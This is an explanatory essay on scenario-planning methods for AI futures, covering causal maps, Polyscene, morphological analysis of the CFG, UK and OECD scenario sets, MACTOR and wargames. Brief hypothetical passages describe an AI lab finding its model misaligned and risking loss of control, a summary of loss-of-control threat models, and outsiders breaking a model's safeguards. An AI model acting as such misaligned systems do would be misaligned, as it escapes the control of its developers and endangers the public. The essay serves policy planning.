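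Following the arrows gives a short story. AI agents become good enough to handle a company's payments without supervision. Thieves learn to trick them, and one weekend 200,000 people don't get paid. Voters who had never thought much about AI now want something done, and legislators propose a licence for any agent that moves money. But banks in a rival country already use such agents, and treasury officials warn that a strict law would drive business to those banks. The law that passes covers only very large payments, and the laboratories continue with a slight delay.

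The signs alone don't determine that ending. If the worry had been stronger or the rivalry weaker, the strict law would have passed. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), describe a technique that deals with this, the fuzzy cognitive map, in which every arrow has a weight. Here is a simplified version with invented weights. Let capabilities affect incidents by 0.5, incidents affect worry by 0.8, and worry affect regulation by 0.5. Let capabilities affect rivalry by 0.5, and rivalry affect regulation by −0.6. If capabilities rise by 10 points, the change in regulation, before it acts back on capabilities, is

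10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2 − 3 = −1

Regulation gets weaker even though the public is more worried. This result depends on the weight of the last arrow, which nobody has measured. If the weight were −0.2 instead of −0.6, regulation would get stronger by 1 point.

Delays also matter. If regulation takes three years to pass and capabilities double in one year, a balancing loop may act too late to be effective. System dynamics, a kind of computer modelling that tracks quantities and feedback over time, can include such delays. Planners combine it with scenarios, but Kunc (2023), in *Integrating system dynamics and scenarios*, sees a gap in understanding of how and why they can do so, and with what effect.

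### If one event fails

The main advantage of causal structure is that it makes a story easier to change. Suppose the attack on the ports in the ministry's scenarios never happens. The writer checks which arrows lead out of the attack and finds only one, to export rules. The writer then checks what else leads into export rules and finds rivalry between the United States and China. If that rivalry is strong enough to produce the restrictions by itself, the writer can keep "Second source". If it isn't, the writer has to remove the restrictions and everything that follows from them. The writer can keep the free Chinese models, because they didn't depend on the attack.

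As with the stolen model, the arrows also show where somebody could intervene. In the story of the missing wages, a campaigner who wants a stricter law could publicise the incident. But the diagram also has an arrow from rivalry to regulation, so an agreement between the two countries to restrict payment agents might do more than publicity.

This is useful only if the arrows are right. Someone who spends years lobbying for an international agreement because of an arrow that a colleague drew hastily may be wasting that time.

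### Loose arrows

Business scholars have complained since the 1980s that scenario planning is more of an art than a science. Wright and colleagues defend the method but accept much of the criticism. The basic version has no formal axioms, and published variants run from five steps to fifteen or more. The group negotiates what counts as plausible, and nothing in the procedure stops junior staff from keeping quiet when a director draws an arrow they think is wrong. People from different professions, such as accountants and engineers, may also mean different things by "cause".

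The arrow from rivalry to export rules, like the one from theft to rules in the stolen-model story, doesn't show whether the cause is enough by itself. Officials might even be using rivalry only as an excuse for rules they want anyway, in which case the rules would stay if relations improved.

The remedy is to write a sentence for each important arrow, giving the mechanism, the rough size of the effect, the delay and an observation that would count against it. For this arrow, a checkable sentence might be: "When officials in Washington believe that China is less than a year behind, they add the best models to the export control list within 18 months." Derbyshire and Wright have proposed a more systematic remedy that separates four kinds of cause, which is discussed later along with their criticisms of the method.

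Wright and colleagues also recommend that a different team attack each finished scenario. They cite a 1989 experiment in which groups that argued in this structured way rated their results higher than groups that sought consensus did. This is some support for the method, though participants' ratings don't show whether the causal links were any more accurate.

Given the objection, a workshop diagram with loosely drawn arrows is good enough for planners to produce four different stories in an afternoon, but not to decide where to spend a budget.

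### Bigger maps

Four stories are too few for some questions. For example, there may be dozens of technical routes to human-level AI, and they share many steps. Thirteen researchers held a workshop in 2009 to draw a road map to human-level AI. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, participants tended to argue for routes that matched their own research, and the road map never appeared. The workshop instead produced a grid of milestones, such as learning at preschool level and reading comprehension. The organisers concluded that there are many routes to human-level AI and that the easiest is hard to identify.

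Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed mapping the paths with Scenario Network Mapping. About 20 people meet for several days and write 30 to 50 small scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional methods. Each scenario becomes a node, and the participants draw arrows between nodes to show causal relations. Each scenario is complete in itself but also belongs to a larger one and contains smaller ones. For example, "robots can do housework" might contain "robots can handle soft objects" and belong to "AI can do most manual jobs". Several routes can run through the same node, so the map can show which advances matter on nearly every route.

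The proposal had weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and Paradice acknowledge that planners normally use such maps for markets and institutions, not the technical parts of an invention. They wrote that the best evidence for the new techniques was the failure of the 2009 workshop, but the failure of one method doesn't show that another would work, especially if the experts disagree as much as before. The number of possible arrows is also a problem. Forty scenarios have 40 × 39, or 1,560, possible arrows between them, and discussing each for one minute would take 26 hours, so participants would have to leave most pairs unexamined.

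The paper ended with a call to begin the work and reported no workshop. Later that year, *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposed a modified version of the technique and a procedure for the workshop. It is unclear whether the workshop took place, so there are no results to judge the idea by.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project did produce a large map, though of a different kind. Its members extended a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk into a set of linked models, and published a summary in 2022. The models cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast it might improve afterwards, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control. In the software version, users can enter their own probabilities and see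 how the conclusions change.

Some of the arrows in that map represent arguments from analogy rather than causes, such as what the evolution of human intelligence suggests about the difficulty of building AI. Someone who changes their mind about evolution may reasonably change their forecast, but nobody can delay AI by intervening in evolution. The map is therefore better suited to finding out why two experts disagree than to choosing where to act, which requires picking out the causal arrows first.

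### Chains of events by software

A computer can examine far more combinations than a workshop can, but someone must first specify exactly what each event requires and changes. IBM built a system called the Scenario Planning Advisor that works this way. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the process. Analysts supply a model of causal forces and judge how likely the steps are. The program converts these likelihoods into penalties, with lower penalties for likelier chains of events. It then searches for many low-penalty chains that would explain the risks the analysts have observed, and groups similar chains into scenarios.

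Polyscene, the three computer scientists' own program, uses no probabilities. It starts from the present and looks for every different ending that a short chain of events can reach:

1. An analyst lists the possible events, with what each requires and what it changes. The analyst also states what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about, and which uncertainties, called drivers, distinguish one future from another.
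2. A script works out the current situation from data such as news reports.
3. The analyst sets a budget, which is the largest number of events a chain may contain.
4. A logic solver searches all the chains within the budget, discards those that break a rule, and returns one for each reachable combination of final driver values.

A causal link in Polyscene has an exact definition. One event links to a later one if it changes something that the later event has as a precondition, and nothing in between changes it again. A chain of events counts as a scenario only if it meets four criteria:

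- It is plausible. Every action has to serve its actor's aims, answer another actor's move, or start a chain that leads to an action which does one of these. The events must also hang together, and no actor may act from a situation that the story has already passed through.
- It is internally consistent, so it never breaks a stated rule, such as that only a united cartel can keep up an embargo.
- It is relevant: something the organisation cares about ends up different.
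- It is challenging, which means that the drivers end up with values other than those the organisation expected.

Each scenario in the set must also end with a different combination of driver values. The program looks for the largest such set within the budget.

Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified oil crisis, set in 1972. If war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States can resupply Israel, and the oil cartel can then impose an embargo. The cartel may also split, which allows the importing economy to grow. The drivers are the cartel's unity and the war. There are 14 possible chains of at most three events, including the empty chain. Ten fail because a war or a split leads to no later action, as in "war breaks out, the cartel splits, the economy grows", where the war has no consequences. Two of the other four aren't relevant because the importer's ability to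 buy oil doesn't change. The two remaining scenarios are war followed by resupply and an embargo, and a split followed by growth.

The larger test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The team described 65 types of event, based on a standard catalogue for classifying news reports, and started from the situation on 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not end up at war, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible endings. With a limit of five events, Polyscene reached eight of them. Five pairs fought in at least one of those eight, and three of these pairs actually fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, did not fight, and neither did the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario.

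Someone picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have about a 2% chance of including all three wars, but that is an easy standard to beat. Seven pairs were already hostile or tense in the starting data, and a list of those seven also includes all three wars. Polyscene improved on that list by leaving out two pairs that stayed at peace. The team wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and it presents the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. For the comparison, it also counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, a looser standard than the one it used for the starting situation.

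The chains are less convincing than the endings. In the chain that leads to the invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, although Iran actually supplied Russia with attack drones. The rules allow this request, and the solver has to find only one valid chain for each ending. An analyst who used this scenario to find the best place to intervene could be misled into focusing on Ukraine's diplomacy with Iran.

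The team ran a second test on four shipping routes, with similar results. Polyscene's scenarios for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but with a blocked canal as the cause instead of attacks on ships. They did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024, because a stoppage takes more events than the budget allowed. In the same month, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail because water in the Panama Canal was low. The scenarios could not have included this under any budget, because nobody had put a railway into the model.

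Software therefore makes the causal arrows precise, but they may still be wrong. To apply Polyscene to the ministry's question, somebody would have to write a list of everything that laboratories, governments and criminals might do with AI. The team found this much harder for shipping than for war, because shipping had no standard catalogue of events. It had to assemble 17 types of event from several sources and decide for itself what each one required and changed.

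## How do planners choose a set of scenarios to write?

The health ministry's grid had room for only two uncertainties, so the ministry left out whether patients would trust diagnoses by AI. That could be a mistake. If patients refuse to let an AI diagnose them, "Shut out" matters much less, and in "Buyer's market" hospitals have cheap models that hardly anyone wants them to use. Adding trust as a third yes-or-no question turns four stories into eight, and some of the new ones might change the ministry's decision.

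The problem is worse for a single narrative, which has to give one answer to every question. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers, and one story covers one of them. The four stories in a two-by-two grid cover only four. Each box contains 128 sets of answers, and the writers choose one for their story, often without noticing that they have made a choice.

### Listing the combinations

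Morphological analysis makes the choice visible. It has five steps:

1. List the parameters that matter.
2. List the states each one could be in.
3. Form every combination of states.
4. Discard the combinations that don't hold together.
5. Group the rest and choose which to write up.

Planners usually do the fourth step by checking pairs of states. If two states can't occur together, planners can discard every combination that contains both. Nine parameters form 36 pairs. If each parameter has two states, each pair of parameters has four pairs of states, so a team checks 144 pairs of states instead of 512 full combinations. With five states each, it checks 900 pairs of states instead of almost two million full combinations.

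A combination describes a world in which, for example, anyone can download a powerful model and no treaty exists. It has no dates and doesn't show which condition came first or why, so planners still have to write the sequence of events that leads to that world.

### Nine questions about AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for a set of AI scenarios it wrote between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 parameters (its published tables list only 22), choosing each because a change in it would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement.

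A second filter, causal independence, cut the list to nine. The team removed parameters that it considered too far upstream, meaning that they mostly act through other parameters on the list. A Chinese move against Taiwan is one of these, because it would affect AI by disrupting the supply of chips and making an arms race likelier. The team also removed parameters that were too far downstream, such as job losses, which depend largely on how much AI can do by itself. These nine remained:

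- Useful agents: AI agents reliably do tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs.
- Automated AI research: agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster.
- Guardrails: safeguards on closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Scalable alignment: there is a known way to make AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge their work.
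- Narrow US lead: the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- Clear front-runner: one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models: anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.
- US–China rivalry: both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI.
- Multilateral agreement: at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most powerful models.

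When the team wrote the stories, it brought back the upstream causes it had cut from the list. An invasion of Taiwan is the central event of an ending called "Hot War", and a shortage of training data explains why progress stalls in another scenario. This approach is sensible because the nine parameters determine how the scenarios differ, while the upstream causes help to explain how each world came about.

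The nine parameters are less independent than the filter's name suggests. In the Centre for Future Generations' table, open-weight models make misuse much more likely, and misuse can affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty. A team that insisted on complete independence would probably have very few parameters left.

Treating each parameter as either true or false is also a simplification. If AI makes research 2.9 times faster, the parameter is false, but it is true whether the speedup is threefold or 100-fold. A parameter that becomes true in 2026 is also treated the same as one that becomes true in 2032. Adding one intermediate state for each parameter would have raised the number of combinations from 512 to 3⁹, or 19,683.

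### From 512 to 210

The Centre for Future Generations doesn't report how many combinations passed its checks, but it gives four examples of what it excluded. The count in this table is the number those four exclusions would leave, not a figure from the Centre.

| Excluded combination | Main reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 512 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | Contradiction | 448 |
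| US–China rivalry, no automated research | Implausible | 336 |
| No scalable alignment, no automated research | Less relevant | 280 |
| Open-weight models, with one of the two guardrail states | Less relevant | 210 |

The rules affect separate groups of parameters, so the total is the product of the combinations left in each group. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations, and two rules together remove three, leaving five. Front-runner, US lead and agreement also have eight, and the rules remove one, leaving seven. Open-weight models and guardrails have four, and the rules remove one, leaving three. No rule affects useful agents, so both of its states remain. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

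The Centre's rule about open-weight models contains an error. The written explanation says that the Centre excluded scenarios with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, because it wanted to concentrate on misuse. The symbols beside it exclude scenarios with open-weight models where guardrails fail, which is nearly the opposite. The total is 210 either way, since each version removes one of the four combinations. The team probably meant the written version, because one of its published endings is about criminals who misuse an open-weight model.

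Only the first rule excludes a combination that is close to impossible. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead over China can't be less than a year. (The Centre's explanation gives the narrow lead as "at least 1 year", but its table has "less than 1 year", and the rule makes sense only with the table's version.) The rule allows an exception for an agreement, under which countries might develop AI together. It doesn't seem to cover a Chinese front-runner. If a Chinese company were two years ahead, there would be a clear front-runner and the American lead would literally be less than a year.

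The second rule depends on the team's judgement that governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a national security priority before it could speed up its own development. But governments can race to build something that doesn't exist yet, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and the definition of rivalry requires only that both governments have launched big projects.

The other two exclusions are editorial choices. For open-weight models, the Centre says it left out the harmless case "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It justifies the alignment rule by saying that misaligned AI is less dangerous if AI can't do research. That's a good reason to ignore alignment in those worlds, but the rule instead keeps only the ones where alignment has been solved. It therefore excludes a world with neither automated research nor scalable alignment,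 which is roughly the world the Centre was writing in. Merging the two alignment states in those worlds would make more sense and give the same count.

Applied in the order shown, the near-contradiction removes 64 combinations, implausibility another 112 and relevance another 126. The largest group is therefore excluded for reasons unrelated to whether the combinations could happen. Planners have to leave some combinations out, and a set of scenarios in which nothing goes wrong would be of little use for testing policies. But a minister who hears that a team "eliminated" a combination will probably assume that it couldn't happen, so the team should give the reason for each exclusion.

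### From combinations to stories

The Centre for Future Generations may have used more rules than these four, but it still had a long list, which the team cut to about ten narratives through discussion. The team looked for "must-have" futures, such as a conflict between the United States and China. It defined a typical case, in which AI research is automated, the American lead is narrow and no treaty exists. It then asked whether changing another parameter, such as alignment or open-weight models, would make a real difference to the story. If not, it didn't write a separate scenario.

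With rivalry added, 12 of the 210 combinations fit that typical case, though they differ on whether anybody knows how to align advanced AI. Putting all 12 into one narrative keeps the set short enough to read, but it can easily hide a danger that arises only when two features occur together.

The team then wrote each scenario year by year. Scenarios with similar early years shared opening text until an event split them. In the "Plateau" scenario, the leading company, FrontierAI, starts a final training run in 2027 with five times more computing power than any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI stocks collapse, and people keep using the cheap, modest tools they already have. In the other, the run succeeds. A competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability four months later, outsiders break its safeguards in December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

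This is a clear branch point, and the steps after it have causes. For instance, governments decline to restrict open models because public services have come to rely on them. But the second ending fits badly with the scenario's premises. "Plateau" assumes that AI reaches a hard ceiling and that agents can't manage long tasks, and then FrontierAI builds an agent that can. Checking for consistency at the start doesn't prevent writers from introducing a contradiction later.

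The project therefore combines all three approaches. It used combinations to choose the worlds, causes to connect the events, and dates to arrange them.

Reviewers also changed the set. The team says it consulted 20 experts, though its appendix names 18, and it excluded anyone working in the AI industry. It borrowed elements of the Delphi method, a way of questioning experts in rounds. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was just as plausible, so the team wrote both endings. It also revised an ending of another scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released strong open-weight models. These changes may well have improved the set, but they didn't come from the table of combinations.

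The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five core scenarios: a plateau, dominance by a few big companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off. Each has two endings. To orient readers, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place the five scenarios, which were developed from nine parameters, on a chart with two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. They warn that these dimensions are "not precisely defined".

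### Government sets

The British government had already used morphological analysis for AI by then. Officials prepared the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. They merged 27 small uncertainties into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The report calls the two extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that was needed for narrowing down the combinations, and it scores the finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

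Merging uncertainties keeps more topics in view than discarding some of them, but a broad uncertainty can contain parts that move in different directions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, which the earlier edition had combined, because a country could use AI everywhere and still keep most of its workers employed. It also moves constraints such as computing power from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty. Its six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, allow 5⁶, or 15,625, possible profiles, of which it describes five.

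The scores show what each edition left out. No scenario in the first set scored above 3 for global cooperation, as its authors avoided benign futures because they wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. Officials therefore had no scenario for testing how a policy would work in a cooperative world. The second edition added one, "Augmented Growth". But the second edition generally assumes that more capable AI is also used more, and its authors acknowledge that powerful AI might meet legal or cultural resistance and spread slowly. The first set included such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use.

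The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), varying mainly the pace of progress, which can stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The report scores each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. The four main scenarios assume that these abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Eight variants relax that assumption, such as "Digital Only AI", in which robots lag behind. The report treats politics only as a possible influence on the pace, so readers can't use its scenarios to compare the outcomes of the same AI under rivalry and under a treaty.

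| Set | What varies | Scenarios | What each one describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 yes-or-no parameters | 5, with 2 endings each | A path, period by period |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | 5 uncertainties with 2 extremes | 5 | The world in 2030, with some account of the path |
| Government Office for Science, second edition | 6 uncertainties scored 1 to 5 | 5 | Mostly the world in 2030, with a few dated turning points |
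| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of progress, with 9 ability scores | 4, with 8 variants | AI in 2030, with a paragraph on how it got there |

Planners have to choose the bottom of the range as well as the top. Hobbs and colleagues worked with information up to October 2025. In their stalled scenario, AI in 2030 succeeds at least half the time on software tasks that take a human expert about four hours. The second British edition gives a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month their paper came out, so their slowest scenario was out of date on this measure when it was published. The test covers only one kind of task, and progress on others could still stall. The lowest British score for capability stands for AI that is substantially better than today's.

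These sets aren't fully independent. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre's project, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. Planners should therefore be careful about treating similar futures in several sets as confirmation.

### What to prepare for first

None of these sets gives probabilities, which seem to be what a planner most needs. A ministry can't prepare equally for five futures. If it doesn't know which are more likely, its minister may come to favour one, as Millett warned that executives do.

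Planners give several reasons for not assigning likelihoods to their scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, not about which was most probable. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, nobody can solve the problem by calculating probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues found that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

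Defence planners have made the fullest case for planning without probabilities. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), Abbass, Bender and colleagues wanted to help the Australian army decide how many vehicles to buy. They argue that estimating probabilities takes a great deal of data, and that the estimates are poor at capturing human behaviour, can't account for shocks and rely on past trends that may not last. They also advise against averaging a fleet's results over all scenarios, since any one of them might happen, and against planning for the worst case, since the army would buy too much. Instead, they score every candidate fleet in every scenario and keep the scores separate.

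The ministry could do the same. Here are invented scores out of ten for its two original options and a compromise:

| | Buyer's market | Second source | One shop | Shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year contract | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Computing centre | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Short contracts and a small centre | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The compromise is never far behind the best option, so a cautious ministry could choose it without estimating any probabilities. But if the other three stories are equally likely, the full computing centre has a higher expected score than the compromise once the chance of "Second source" passes 5/11, or about 45%. The ministry only has to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below 45%, and if it can't tell, the compromise is the safer choice.

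Planners can do a lot without probabilities, but they still need them when different options do well in different futures. Scenario writers also make judgements of likelihood themselves, for example when they discard a combination as implausible. The second British edition puts likelihoods outside its scope, yet it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, which suggests that "Open Frontier", where many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely scenarios. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, not to stall or accelerate. Planners would find it useful to have such judgements in one place, with the reasons for them.

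It would still be a mistake to print a percentage next to each finished story. The British scenarios can overlap, and the OECD's don't cover every possibility, so the percentages for either set wouldn't have to add up to 100. It's better to assign probabilities to the parameters, because each has a definition that somebody can check. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a treaty will bind 20 countries by 2030, and how much that chance falls if the United States and China are racing. The 512 combinations don't overlap and leave nothing out, so their probabilities add up to 100%. Millett's software at Battelle worked in much this way.

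## How do planners find the actors and their dilemmas?

The Centre for Future Generations lists a treaty as a yes-or-no parameter, but a treaty exists only if particular governments sign it, and each gives something up by signing. After choosing a combination of conditions, a writer still has to work out who brings them about, what those people want and which of their choices would be hard. Planners do some of this on paper, and many do the rest by gathering people to play the parts.

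### Testing the list

Most teams start with the actors in the news. For the story of the stolen model, these are the laboratory, its government and the rival state. To test the list, a team can take the events one at a time and ask four questions about each:

| Event | Who could start it? | Who could block it? | Who would pay? | Who would be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the coding | Laboratory's managers | Chip suppliers | Investors | Junior programmers |
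| Rival steals the model | Rival's intelligence service, a disloyal employee | Security staff, cloud company | Rival's treasury | Laboratory's investors |
| Government imposes security rules | President, legislators | Courts, industry lobbyists | Laboratories and their customers | Small AI companies |

The cloud company that runs the laboratory's computers wasn't on the original list, but it may be able to stop the theft, and a single employee could make the theft easy. The team can probably drop any actor that appears in none of the table's cells. But the team fills in the table from its own knowledge, so it may again miss people it left off the list. Foresight4Food's *Actors*, a guide for planners, recommends bringing in real stakeholders or realistic stand-ins, and asking whose knowledge the exercise leaves out.

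Governments and companies also contain people who disagree. Arcade, Godet and colleagues point out in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method* that "the state" in a study of Paris airports included both a civil aviation directorate and a finance ministry, which wanted different things. Splitting every actor like this would make the analysis impossible, so they limit the total to 10 to 20. They add that people in interviews rarely reveal their own strategy but talk readily about everyone else's, and a team that collects enough of these accounts gets a fairly coherent picture.

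### Scoring influence

Michel Godet, a French scenario planner, developed MACTOR in the 1980s to make better use of information about actors. The planning team writes down each actor's aims and its means of acting on the others, identifies the issues they will fight over, and records where each actor stands. It then ranks every actor's priorities, estimates who has power over whom, and turns the unsettled contests into questions to answer in the scenarios.

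In a small invented case, the objective is for a laboratory to hold back its next model until outsiders have tested it. Influence runs from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong), and positions from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour).

| | Influence on laboratory | Influence on its government | Influence on rival government | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | – | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Its government | 4 | – | 2 | +1 |
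| Rival government | 1 | 3 | – | +3 |

The laboratory doesn't want the delay. Its government would like the test but fears losing time, and the rival would welcome a chance to catch up.

The rival has little direct influence on the laboratory, but it can act through the laboratory's government. MACTOR gives an indirect route the strength of its weaker link and adds it to the direct score:

total influence of i on j = dᵢⱼ + Σₖ min(dᵢₖ, dₖⱼ)

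where dᵢⱼ is the direct score and k is any third actor. For the rival and the laboratory this gives 1 + min(3, 4) = 4. Adding up each actor's direct influence gives 3 for the laboratory, 6 for its government and 4 for the rival. With indirect influence the totals are 6, 8 and 8, so the rival now matters as much as the laboratory's own government.

In the airport study, the same calculation moved local residents' associations up to second place among six actors. They strongly influenced the state, because residents vote, and the state influenced everybody. A team that listed only powerful actors would have missed them, which is a good reason to ask who would be harmed. The charter airlines came last, so Arcade and colleagues conclude that the airport authority should have courted the scheduled airlines instead. They note that the charter companies were in trouble by 1989. But they were looking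 back at 1978 from 1990 and redrew the table of actors from memory, so this doesn't test whether the method can predict events.

The influence scores also don't show in which direction one actor pushes another. MACTOR multiplies each position by a weight for the actor's power. In a simplified version, where each weight is the actor's total divided by the average total, the positions become −2.5 for the laboratory, +1.1 for its government and +3.3 for the rival. The rival looks like the most effective supporter of the delay. But its main influence on the laboratory's government comes from being close behind, and a government that feels a rival close behind will not want a delay, so the rival's power works against the delay it wants. A team would probably notice this if it discussed the numbers, but might miss it if it only ran the software.

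### Playing the parts

In a tabletop exercise the organisers don't score the actors' influence. They let people try to use it. The details vary, but an exercise usually goes like this:

1. The organisers write a starting situation and assign roles, such as the president, the head of a laboratory or the leader of a rival state.
2. Each player gets a briefing that the others can't see. The head of the laboratory might learn that a safety team has found something worrying, and the rival's leader that a spy works in the building.
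3. Each turn stands for a period, perhaps three months. Players bargain, in public or in corners, and then declare what they do. They may keep some actions secret.
4. A game master decides what happens as a result, by judgement, by fixed rules or with dice, and tells each player as much as that actor would find out. Then the next turn begins.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. In one of them, as Kokotajlo recalls in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, someone proposed using the new AI researchers to build a lie detector that works on people. The team thought this was probably possible, and it changed the course of the game. Two governments negotiating a treaty could now question each other's leaders every day about cheating, which made it possible to rely on a treaty that nobody would otherwise have trusted. The president also used the machine to test his subordinates'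 loyalty and found that many were disloyal, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says that nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before. The writers considered turning one of the games directly into their scenario, but decided against it.

Other groups have adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise. In *AGI Animals Wargame*, Sentient Futures describes a version about the future of farm animals. It chose players for their potential influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their knowledge. The roles included governments, AI laboratories, meat companies and the media. The players negotiated in character for four rounds over three hours. The organisers had first run the original game once, unchanged, to learn how it worked.

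Intelligence Rising is a longer-running exercise about an AI race. Teams play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. After 43 games over four years, its organisers report that races are destabilising, that the interests of companies and their governments are hard to reconcile, and that an unexpected crisis can change the course of a game. They also report that players often negotiate international agreements, which then come under strain, and that cybersecurity matters a lot. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience more than on a count of results.

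RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such games, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. They simulate AI crises so that policymakers, industry leaders and others can practise deciding what to do.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Language models play some of the characters in an open-ended war game, and people play with or against them. The main aim is to learn how people and conversational AI can work together. Such software is useful to scenario teams because it can play the same situation a hundred times, which ministers would not do. But runs of the same model are not independent opinions, and they may all repeat whatever the model absorbed about how such stories go.

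### What if nobody agrees?

A dilemma is a choice in which every option requires an actor to give up something it wants to keep. Players in a good exercise run into dilemmas without being told to look for them. Planners can also look for them deliberately using drama theory, which Nigel Howard began to develop in the early 1990s and Jim Bryant later extended. In its practical version, confrontation analysis, planners compare what each side asks for with what each would do if the talks failed.

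Suppose a laboratory finds signs that its newest AI is misaligned. A rival laboratory is two months behind. The leader proposes that both stop training for three months. The rival would prefer that only the leader stop.

| | Leader's proposal | Rival's proposal | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops for three months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rival stops for three months | Yes | No | No |

Every option the leader can take on its own has a serious drawback. If it carries on, it may lose control of its AI. If it stops alone, it will be a month behind when it starts again. It could ask its government to make the rival stop, but officials might take over the project, and the news might leak.

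The talks create further problems. The leader will threaten to go on training unless the rival stops too, but if the danger is real, carrying out that threat would endanger the leader itself. The better the leader's evidence of danger, the more confidently the rival can expect it to stop anyway. Howard's theory treats this as a dilemma about a threat, because the side that makes the threat has reason not to carry it out.

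The leader also has to persuade a rival that may prefer the race to a joint pause, and may suspect that the warning is a trick to protect a shrinking lead. The leader could publish its evidence. If the rival trained its AI in much the same way, the evidence might make it worry about its own AI and want the pause too. But publishing could also reveal how the leader's model works.

Trust remains a problem even if both want to stop. Either could keep training in a data centre the other doesn't know about, and the leader has to worry that both its own managers and the rival's will be tempted to. Inspectors would help, and so would the lie detectors from Kokotajlo's game.

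Unlike ordinary game theory, drama theory assumes that people under this kind of pressure change what they want, often because of emotion. A chief executive who has calculated that continuing is too dangerous might continue anyway after his rival humiliates him in public. This makes the theory useful to scenario writers, who often need an actor to do something unwise and have to explain why.

A team can use the comparison in an exercise without learning the rest of the theory. Before the talks start, each player privately writes down what they will ask for and what they will do if they don't get it. If a player would hate to carry out their own fallback, the organisers have probably found a dilemma, and the ways out of it are natural branch points.

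Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, thought drama theory might predict behaviour more accurately than classic game theory because it is more realistic. But he noted that when the researchers Bennett and McQuade wanted to test hypotheses from drama theory, they used role-playing to find out how people would behave.

### Students against game theorists

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand, heard a story about role-playing from Contact Energy, an electricity company. Its executives had played the managers of competing generators before a new market opened. Their behaviour in the game was so different from what they expected to happen that they ignored it. They then tried game theory, which didn't help. The company's trading manager told Green that the role-playing had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt them.

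To test this, Green took six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and an argument inside British Steel about an investment, and disguised them where necessary so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Participants had to pick the actual decision from a list. Some students read the description and used their judgement. Others received one role each, met in groups and acted out the conflict, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 sent predictions.

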